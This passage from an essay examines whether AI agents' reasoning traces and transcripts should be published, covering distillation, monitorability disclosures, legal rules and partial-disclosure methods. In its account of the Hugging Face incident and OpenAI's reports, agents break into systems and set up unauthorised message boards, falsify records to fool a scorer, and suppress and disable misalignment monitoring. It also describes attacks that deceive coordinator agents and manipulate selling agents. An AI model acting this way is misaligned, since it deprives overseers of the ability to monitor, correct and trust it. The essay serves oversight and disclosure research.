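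*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports the experiment closest to publishing agents' transcripts. The researchers trained a student model on records of another agent using websites. The student completed 41.5% of its tasks after training on the full records and 33.6% after training on records without the reasoning. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters, about half the average length, gave 31.0%, and cutting it off at 250 gave 26.8%. Incomplete reasoning was therefore worse for the student than none, though a copier could return to 33.6% by deleting the incomplete passages. If this holds more widely, a developer could publish excerpts of the reasoning without giving copiers much more than a log of actions would.

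Another defence is to rewrite traces so that student models learn little from them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), one small student model scored 74.9% on school mathematics problems after training on the original traces, 13.6% after training on rewritten ones, and 6.1% after training on answers alone. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) finds that earlier methods of this sort leave visible damage or make the reasoning hard for people to follow.

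Rewriting also defeats the purpose of publication, because a rewritten trace is no longer a record of how the agent decided. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. A company can do that for a suspicious account, but on a public web page everyone, including auditors, would get the altered text.

How much a publication helps copiers also depends on its size. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each main experiment, and the campaigns Anthropic describes were far larger, so a few hundred transcripts released for an audit would probably add little. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that copiers can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct querying. Copiers can already train on the public traces of models like DeepSeek-R1. When trained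 on those traces, the Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench, the same score as when it was trained on reasoning reconstructed from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The danger is greatest when a developer publishes large numbers of traces from a model that is clearly better than any open one.

Copying mainly harms developers, as Google acknowledges, and public scrutiny may be worth a commercial loss to one company. Anthropic has a more serious worry, that copies will lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. This is a reason to be especially careful with traces about dangerous subjects, which are of little use for understanding how agents bargain.

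### Choosing which agent to deceive

A reasoning graph of a whole group shows which agents report to which, and whose claims the others accept. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) explains how an attacker could use such a graph to find the most important agents, such as those that receive messages from many others or that link parts of the group. The group's design may also be worth stealing, since working out how to connect agents can take a lot of money and expertise.

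Suppose six worker agents communicate only through a coordinator. An attacker who deceives the coordinator can affect every worker, but one who deceives a worker can reach the others only if the coordinator passes the falsehood on. If all seven agents communicate directly, no single agent is as important, but any agent that knows a secret can send it to all the others.

*Topology Matters* (2025) measured how these arrangements affect leaks by giving one agent private information and having another try to extract it over up to ten rounds. More secrets leaked when the agents had more connections and when the attacker was closer to its target. Groups in which every agent could contact every other were among the most vulnerable, while chains and trees protected secrets best. The model affected how much leaked, but not which arrangements were safest. Leakage rose sharply in the first few rounds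 and then levelled off, so an attacker who knows where to start may succeed before anyone notices.

An attacker could learn a lot from a map of a real agent system. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could post on the message board under any name, so a diagram of who assigned work to whom would have shown an attacker which name to forge.

Deleting the agents' names may not hide which agents were talking to each other. *Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who has the agents' messages in order and tries to infer this structure from them. It offers a defence that disguises the structure without changing how the system behaves. *Phantom Structure Injection* instead adds decoy structure, and *Illusion* mentions another method that shows outsiders a fabricated transcript. These methods may be reasonable for a company protecting its product, but in a public record they would mislead honest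 researchers too.

A hostile reader can also learn which arguments work on an agent. If the bicycle seller's trace becomes public, every later buyer can see that a hard-luck story worked and could tell a similar one. Nobody seems to have measured how much reading an agent's traces helps people manipulate it.

Attackers may be able to learn some of this without published reasoning. *Phantom Structure Injection* assumes an attacker who can only send questions to a system and read its final answers, and anyone can try out hard-luck stories on a selling agent. The seller's owner may benefit more from the trace than attackers do, because the owner can change the agent, for example by telling it to ignore claims it can't check. The operators of a message board could require signed messages and verify them. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it in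 public, and agents' owners could likewise fix the weaknesses they find in a transcript before they release it.

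## What do laboratories, researchers and governments disclose now?

The companies behind the leading models withhold most of the models' reasoning, so the owners of agents that run on those models can't publish it. If the bicycle buyer ran on a current Claude or GPT model, its owner could publish the instructions, messages and tool calls, but at most a summary of the reasoning trace.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and encrypted text

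Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for people who build software on Claude, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. No setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to ask for it. Each response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can send back at the next step so that Claude can continue from it. Customers pay for all of this reasoning whether or not they can read any of it. Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse. Several of its newer models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer if asked.

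According to *extended thinking*, an older Anthropic guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries on request, in some cases only after a customer has verified its organisation. Its system discards encrypted reasoning if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, or moves the conversation to another organisation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also discards reasoning if someone has edited the preceding conversation. OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation.

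Google offers developers summaries of its model's "raw thoughts", according to *Gemini thinking*, and xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes reasoning that xAI encrypts before returning it. DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights, instead returns the reasoning as ordinary text next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. An older DeepSeek guide told users they could "view, display, and distill it".

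| Model | What a customer can read |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary, on request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary, on request |
| Gemini | A summary |
| Grok 4.7 | Encrypted reasoning |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The full reasoning |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) | The full reasoning |

The last row shows that disclosure can differ between models from the same company. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host the open model can pass its raw reasoning on to users, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". A company can't hide the reasoning of a model once it has released the weights, because whoever runs the model can read every word it produces.

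In September 2024, OpenAI gave a reason for secrecy besides preventing copying: a hidden chain of thought gave it a unique opportunity to monitor its models. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, explains that if customers could see the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train it to look good, which can make it less useful for monitoring. This is a fairly good argument against showing raw traces to every customer, but a much weaker one against showing them to an auditor in confidence, since an auditor's reaction needn't affect sales.

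The essay also points out that outsiders have no tools for checking whether a summary matches the original reasoning. Readers of a published summary of an agent's trace therefore have to trust both that the trace reflects what produced the decision and that the summary reflects the trace. The Hugging Face investigators, who could check this, found that a model's write-up did not make clear that one agent was being deceptive.

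### Reporting on reasoning that stays hidden

Developers publish some measurements of the reasoning they withhold, mostly in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers publish tests of how clear, coherent and faithful their models' reasoning is.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out what such reports should contain. They argue that monitorability, or how well someone could catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning, depends on five conditions. The model must write its reasoning down, it must need to do so for hard problems, people must be able to read the reasoning, and the reasoning must reflect what the model did. Fifth, a monitor that reads the reasoning must catch harmful behaviour, and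 do so better than one that sees only the model's actions.

The first version of the paper, for a July 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, called for developers to disclose four indicators and give outsiders access. The November version counts access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's design, because a model can write a trace and still do much of its reasoning outside it. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October and gave all three the same marks.

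| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Result for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
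| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning improves monitoring | Full |

If a monitor that sees only actions catches 60 of 100 sabotage attempts, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 85, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the uplift fell to 2 points, either the reasoning would have become less informative or monitors would have become better at judging actions alone. In either case, preserving readable reasoning would matter less.

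Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. Researchers can plant cues or alter the trace, as in the experiments described earlier. They can also test for hidden codes by rewording the trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader could not see.

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, because each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. That is a generous reading of their results, in which uplift is the only one of the five indicators that any developer has fully disclosed. Google DeepMind, for example, has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not systematically report it in its safety reports. Even the full disclosures on uplift don't let readers compare companies, since each uses different tasks and measures. The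 audit also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Choosing the indicators involved a good deal of judgement. The paper scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative they were and whether an outsider could verify them, and about ten researchers were then asked whether the scores seemed reasonable. The chosen set mostly leaves out measures of what makes reasoning less reliable, such as how much pressure a developer's training puts on it. Outsiders often can't verify these measures, and companies consider them commercially sensitive. The omission is understandable, but it means that someone reading the full set could learn that a model's traces had become less faithful without learning that the company had trained on them.

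None of the five indicators covers interaction between agents, either. A monitor that reads one agent's trace at a time could score well on detection and still miss a plan that several agents had divided among themselves. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) comes closer to addressing this. Under the proposal, companies would report, with outside verification, how far a model's design might let it reason, or let copies of it communicate, without producing readable text. The suggested rough measure is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

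Companies have already disclosed some unfavorable findings about how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and said that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra was also substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes the earlier evidence that models are bad at this less reassuring. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative.

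OpenAI released Astra despite what it had reported. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. But the disclosure let outsiders object, and a US senator was among those who pressed OpenAI about the model.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Some outsiders see more than the public does. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models with METR, which also received raw reasoning under agreed terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

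The Hugging Face investigation examined one incident in far more depth. Its terms are public because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe them. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and on July 29 OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. At OpenAI's request, the questions also covered whether the hacking test had contributed.

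Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation's scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. Several OpenAI researchers did, however, tell the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

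OpenAI first planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of records.

Apart from the scope and terms, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. To let readers judge the effect, they state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important without the text acknowledging it. The acknowledged removals include details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed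 thirty in public.

METR had previously described the access a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's summary lets readers compare that with the access the investigators got.

| What METR wanted | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
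| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since training was out of scope |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. Such removal would have been out of scope as well.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could delete text, and it will decide whether to invite the same investigators back. In aviation, by contrast, accident investigators don't need the airline's permission.

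The investigators' account supports this to some extent. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They also say that OpenAI gave them more data whenever they showed that what they had was inadequate.

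Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote that week, and it includes much that embarrasses OpenAI. It also changed the public explanation of the attack. The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators found that this was probably not the main motive. The report can't show whether OpenAI has a wider problem, because OpenAI did not agree to have that question investigated. The limits on scope therefore seem more damaging than the redactions, which the investigators could at least describe.

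OpenAI has also published agents' reasoning itself, in a report on agents that suppressed and disabled its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The report prints reasoning from subordinate agents next to what OpenAI calls "plain-language interpretations", so readers can compare the two. They can't do this with the paraphrases in the Hugging Face report.

### What multi-agent researchers can release

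Researchers who study agents built on closed models have the same problem as the bicycle buyer's owner. Five of the 2026 studies described earlier show what they do about it:

- **Messages only.** Anthropic's account of its employees' second-hand market prints the agents' haggling but not their reasoning, although Anthropic is the one company that could have published Claude's.
- **Explanations on request.** Yao, Chen and Zhang asked their Gemini agents to explain their choices and printed a passage of the replies.
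- **Notes.** Erdogan and colleagues had each agent write a private note with every move, and quote some of these notes.
- **Patterns in the reasoning.** Kundu and colleagues report how often different arguments appeared in nine models' reasoning. Unless they had special access, what they read from the closed models was a summary, or an explanation in the answer itself.
- **Reasoning and internal activity.** The study of a DeepSeek model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma compares the raw trace, sentence by sentence, with what was happening inside the network. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do this with their closed models.

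The notes are a sensible substitute, because researchers can publish them in full and other teams can collect them in the same way. But an agent writes a note because someone asked for it, and it may reason quite differently before writing. Studies that compare open and closed models have a further problem. If betrayal appears in a DeepSeek agent's trace but not in a Claude agent's summary, the agents may have reasoned differently, or the model that wrote the summary may have left it out.

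Some teams release much more than excerpts. Cemri and colleagues did so in 2025, as did Zhang, Yin and colleagues. Both collections concern agents that failed at ordinary tasks such as programming. There seems to be no public collection of similar size that shows the raw reasoning on both sides when agents bargain or compete.

Conference rules encourage openness without requiring it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they provide their code and data, and they can answer no if they explain why. NeurIPS accepts limited access to closed models as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The checklist also asks about possible harms to society and about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. A team with transcripts of agents planning a break-in would have to address the safeguards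 question, but a team with transcripts of agents fixing prices could reasonably think it did not apply.

### Agent products and the cards they publish

Companies that sell finished agents tend to disclose less about safety than the developers of the underlying models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. A system card for the underlying model doesn't supply this missing information, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the other agents it interacts with.

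Agents publish some information for one another. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, skills, web address and login method. By design, the protocol lets agents work together without revealing their memory, plans or tools.

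The bicycle buyer's card might state that it negotiates for second-hand goods. It would omit the $80 limit and the habit of splitting the difference, so a seller could not use it to work out what price to ask. The seller also could not use it to check that the buyer pays honest sellers. DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, could not base a proof on the card. The issuer can sign the card cryptographically, which helps show who issued it but not how the agent will behave. The protocol avoids most of the risks of mutual transparency, but it does not support the kind of cooperation that depends on that transparency.

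### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the removal.

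Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public can't obtain these reports through a records request. The larger developers also send the office their summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly overview of the incidents.

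The Hugging Face attack might not count as a critical safety incident. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some of their records to fool a scorer, but whether that meets that condition is debatable.

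The European Union's AI Act divides information in a similar way. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They must also give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and inform businesses that build on a model about its abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. They publish a summarised version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

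Neither law requires a company to publish a reasoning trace or a transcript. The European code's list of tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk includes colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. SB 53 has no equivalent provision on interaction between AI systems. Its definitions refer to what a frontier model does. They could presumably cover hundreds of copies acting together, but they don't require the developer to explain how the copies influenced one another.

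The AI Act also requires providers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. It has no matching requirement for an agent that negotiates only with other agents to tell them what it is or whom it represents.

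## Can partial disclosure keep the benefits and limit the risks?

California and the European Union already divide safety information between the public and the authorities. Holders of agent transcripts could similarly decide which parts to release, to whom and when. Computer security specialists have debated such decisions for decades, and their experience is a good place to start, although agents differ from ordinary software in ways that matter here.

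### What computer security learned

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system for encoding military messages should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Users then need to protect only a small key, which they can change whenever they suspect a leak.

The bicycle buyer's agent fails this test because its habit of splitting the difference is part of its design, and sellers can exploit it. Its $80 limit, by contrast, is like a key, because the owner sets a new one for every purchase. The agent that guards two storerooms passes because publishing its rule does no harm as long as each night's draw stays secret.

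Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this tradition. They concede that secrecy helps protect a well-built system a little, because an attacker first has to find out how it works. But secrecy can also give the system's makers a false sense of security, and it keeps out people who might have found the flaws.

One theme of Hall and colleagues' paper is that engineers should state what a system does not protect against. They want AI developers to do this thoroughly enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it. For example, a publisher of agent transcripts could state that it has removed names and addresses but that a seller's neighbours might still recognise the bike being sold.

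Most people can't judge whether encryption works, but they can trust it more because experts can examine it. The agents' owners in Anthropic's second-hand market needed similar help, because those with weaker agents didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

The remaining theme is that many people looking at a system will find flaws that a few would miss. Someone who finds a flaw can publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure, or tell the maker privately and wait before publishing, which is called coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits, a security company, writes in its blog post *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that current best practice is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available.

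Anthropic (2026) does this on a large scale for flaws that its models find in open-source software. It first publishes only a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing a single word would change the hash, so readers can later check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the description. Once the software's maintainers have the report, Anthropic adds how severe the flaw seems. It names the software only when the disclosure window closes. This delay protects users only if the flaws are fixed in the meantime, and by November 2, 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, about one in eight.

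Outside scrutiny can also expose defences that don't work. Companies including AOL and Netflix once released customer data with the names removed, and researchers worked out who some of the customers were. Hall and colleagues say such demonstrations made organisations more careful about what they publish. Agent transcripts can also identify people after their names are removed. A transcript may still describe a ten-year-old folding bike with a bad latch that sold for $65, and anyone who finds the old advertisement can find the seller.

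Hall and colleagues also warn against copying security's rules wholesale. A company can usually publish a program without publishing its users' data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and releasing the weights can expose some of that data. Publishing the measures that a system optimises can make the system less useful because people game them, a problem with no close equivalent in security. Deciding who deserves advance warning is also harder. If a transcript shows that a certain hard-luck story works on a selling agent, the agent's owner has a stake, as do the model's developer and the owners of every similar agent.

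### Publishing AI research

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics, also borrowing from that field, argued that bad actors could easily build such a model themselves, and two master's students at Brown University made and published a copy to prove the point.

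Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the analogy with software flaws was weak. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but there is no similar way to correct people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Criminals had recently exploited that habit by faking a chief executive's voice on the phone.

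In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the effect of publication depends on how likely attackers and defenders are to learn the same thing anyway, how well each can use it, and whether defenders have a fix that is practical to apply everywhere. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress.

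By these criteria, some agent transcripts are much safer to publish than others. If a hard-luck story works on only one seller's agent, the owner can fix the agent before publication. If it works on every agent built on the same model, publication could help fraudsters for months, until thousands of owners act or the developer retrains the model.

AI models have since become good at finding flaws in other people's software, and the old rules suit these flaws well. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, because over 99% had no patch yet. The model also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and announced the attack publicly in July. In both cases, Anthropic could tell an obvious person who could act on the information, which is often not possible with flaws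 in how agents behave.

### When silence gives the answer away

Economic theory predicts that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose good news can force nearly all the others to disclose too.

Suppose many companies sell bargaining agents, and the agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company can prove its agent's quality at no cost by publishing records, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, customers expect 50, so every company above 50 does better by publishing. The companies that stay silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst companies have nothing to gain from publishing, and customers treat silence as a sign of very poor quality.

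DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace this result, called unravelling, to economists' work in the early 1980s and review how it can fail. One reason is cost. Suppose that preparing the records costs a company as much as 10 points of quality. If companies below some quality t stay silent, the silent average is t/2, and a company at t is indifferent when

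t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Companies below 20 therefore keep quiet. A cost of 50 or more would silence everyone.

Unravelling can also stop if customers don't know who is able to publish. Suppose half the companies can't release their agents' reasoning, whatever its quality, because they use models whose developers withhold it. Customers can't tell which companies these are. If the other half publish only above t, the average quality of the silent companies is

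(50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100).

A company at t is indifferent between publishing and withholding when this average equals t, which happens when t is about 41. Companies with fairly poor agents can then withhold their reasoning and be mistaken for companies that have no choice. This resembles the present situation, in which most leading developers withhold raw reasoning.

A company may also want to show its records to one audience but not another. Transcripts that prove an agent's honesty to customers might let competitors copy the model. In bargaining, the intended reader can also use the information against the person who disclosed it, since a seller who learns that a buyer's limit is $80 may charge $80. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses people in this position, who lose out if the other side learns everything about them. It finds that full disclosure is only one of many possible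 outcomes, and that in some of them people do worse than if they had no way to prove anything.

Finally, some records are dangerous to publish. A company that withholds transcripts of its agents planning a break-in may be protecting the public, so customers can't treat its silence as an admission of wrongdoing. But a company with something to hide can give the same reason, and only someone who has seen the records can tell whether it's true.

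In practice, customers don't seem to have held silence against companies enough to make them all disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton look for a way to disclose information that the other side would find useful but could also exploit. In their example, two countries are close to war over some territory. The first proposes a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second country could prevent this by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and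 the first country would then attack there. Without the inspection, the first country wouldn't risk an attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So a strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the two fight a war that harms them both.

With conditional disclosure, each player submits a program that reveals the player's secrets only if the other player's program will do the same and follow an agreed plan. A player that submits anything else learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as under that punishment. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

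Like CliqueBot, their simplest programs recognise only one another's exact text. A more flexible version builds on Oesterheld's simulating program and shares its small weakness, which is that it sometimes cooperates without checking. If the chance of this is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Conditional disclosure might have rescued the sale that failed between the Claude seller, whose item cost it 22.4, and the GPT buyer, who valued the item at 26.6. Each agent could have revealed its figure on the condition that the other was bound to trade at the midpoint, 24.5. However, the theory assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure. A buyer program may be able to prove that its instructions contain a limit of 26.6, but not that its owner would refuse to pay more. An owner who expects a midpoint deal has a reason to put a lower limit in the instructions, because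 that would lower the price.

An agent's code may also contain its secrets, in which case reading the code reveals them before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other in full but report only what their programs have agreed to release. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar setup using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. Inside it, an inventor's agent describes an invention to an investor's agent. If they don't reach a deal, the system deletes the conversation so the investor can't steal the idea.

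*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would take advantage of this protection. Ten models played the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs, and a judge model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described the conversation as unprotected and 0.45 when it described it as protected. Adding a technical check that confirmed the protection raised the average only to 0.47, but the models reacted to this check very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53. When the check failed, the average fell to 0.09, and all ten models revealed less than when the prompt claimed protection without a check.

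So a swindler could get many of these agents to reveal more just by telling them that the channel was secure. Newer models may weigh the evidence better, and the experiment used simulated checks instead of real hardware. Even so, an owner would be wise to have ordinary software verify the hardware before giving the agent any secrets. Secure hardware could also harm outsiders, because it would hide two sellers fixing a price as well as it protects an inventor's idea.

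### Short claims and spot checks

Agents may be able to cooperate while revealing much less than their full reasoning. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a trader agent proposed financial trades to a risk manager agent, both running on GPT-4.1. The trader could attach a short explanation and four claims in a fixed format: whether the trade was a hedge or speculation, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price movements was within bounds, and how confident the trader was. The risk manager audited each proposal with probability q, checking one to four of the claims against the truth.

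The researchers focused on borderline trades, which were only just within the limits. Without claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of these when q was 0 and none when q was 1. With claims, it approved over 96% at every value of q. At q = 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff on these trades averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Fewer than 1% of all approved trades broke the limits. Checking one randomly chosen claim per audit worked about as well as checking all four.

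The comparison with silence is less impressive than it looks, because the rules required the risk manager to reject nearly all borderline proposals that came without claims. The audits don't seem to have mattered much, since the combined payoff with no audits, 1.64, was as high as at any other setting.

Bańka and Chudziak's own model gives another reason to doubt that the audits kept the trader honest. Suppose a false claim earns the trader V if it succeeds and costs it L if an audit exposes it, and let p be the chance of exposure. Leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, honesty pays only if

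p(V + L) ≥ V.

With V = 2 and L = 1, the strongest incentive to lie in the experiment, p has to be at least 2/3 to deter lying. Only 30% of proposals were audited in that test, so lying should have been the better strategy, yet just 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. Perhaps GPT-4.1 tends not to lie in this setting, in which case an agent that lies more readily might have exploited the system. The experiment also had no version with free-form explanations alone, so it can't show whether the fixed format helped.

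The format still seems worth trying for publication. A selling agent could publish a claim that it set its price without reading any competitor's plans, and an auditor could check a random sample of such claims against the transcripts. The public would learn far less than it would from a full trace, but competitors would have little to copy.

### Delay, redaction and summaries

Delaying publication helps when the information becomes harmless with time, as a buyer's price limit does once the sale is over, or a software flaw does once everyone has installed the fix. Delayed information can still be useful. Wijk and colleagues published their report on August 26, about six weeks after the period they studied. But delay doesn't make a home address safe to publish. It also does little to reduce the risk of revealing a habit that an agent still has, or to prevent collusion, as in the Danish concrete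 market.

Redaction preserves the exact wording of what remains. A summary covers more of the reasoning but loses the wording, and it can mislead. Readers can't check either version against the original.

Hashes like Anthropic's would help with this. If a publisher posts hashes of the full transcripts at the start, an auditor who later sees the originals can confirm that nobody has changed them since. The publisher should add random characters to a short record before hashing it. Otherwise, a reader could guess a price limit, calculate the hash and see whether it matches. A hash also can't show that the original record was accurate, and some of the Hugging Face agents had already falsified theirs.

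### Aggregate statistics

Statistics can describe agents' behaviour without exposing any one transcript. In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of transcripts from tests that it keeps private. Statistics also give other agents less to exploit than transcripts do. In some of the experiments described earlier, agents bargained better with coarse information than with exact figures.

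However, readers have to accept the categories that the analyst chose. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to chart the Hugging Face agents' messages by purpose and by hour. The classifier was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. They disclosed the merger, but a less careful publisher might not.

Statistics can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a report says that 12 of 69 owners set a limit above $100, and a corrected version, issued after one owner withdraws, says 11 of 68. Anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that this owner's limit was above $100. Differential privacy, which Hall and colleagues discuss as a response to the failures of anonymisation, limits this risk by adding random noise. It guarantees that including one person's data makes no published result more than e^ε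 times as likely, where the publisher chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. The standard method then changes a count by 10 on average, which would make the counts useless in a study of 69 owners but hardly matter in one of 10,000.

### Auditors and cryptographic proofs

Giving auditors the full records in confidence preserves the most detail, but the public then has to trust the auditors and the terms they work under. The limits OpenAI set on the Hugging Face investigation show how much those terms matter.

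Auditors' time is also scarce. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible software flaws by early November, but the outside security firms it hired had reviewed only 6,376. About 94% of those were real, so the models were finding real flaws much faster than people could confirm them. Transcripts may be even slower to review, because an agent's motive is much harder to confirm than a software flaw, which a security firm can reproduce on its own computers.

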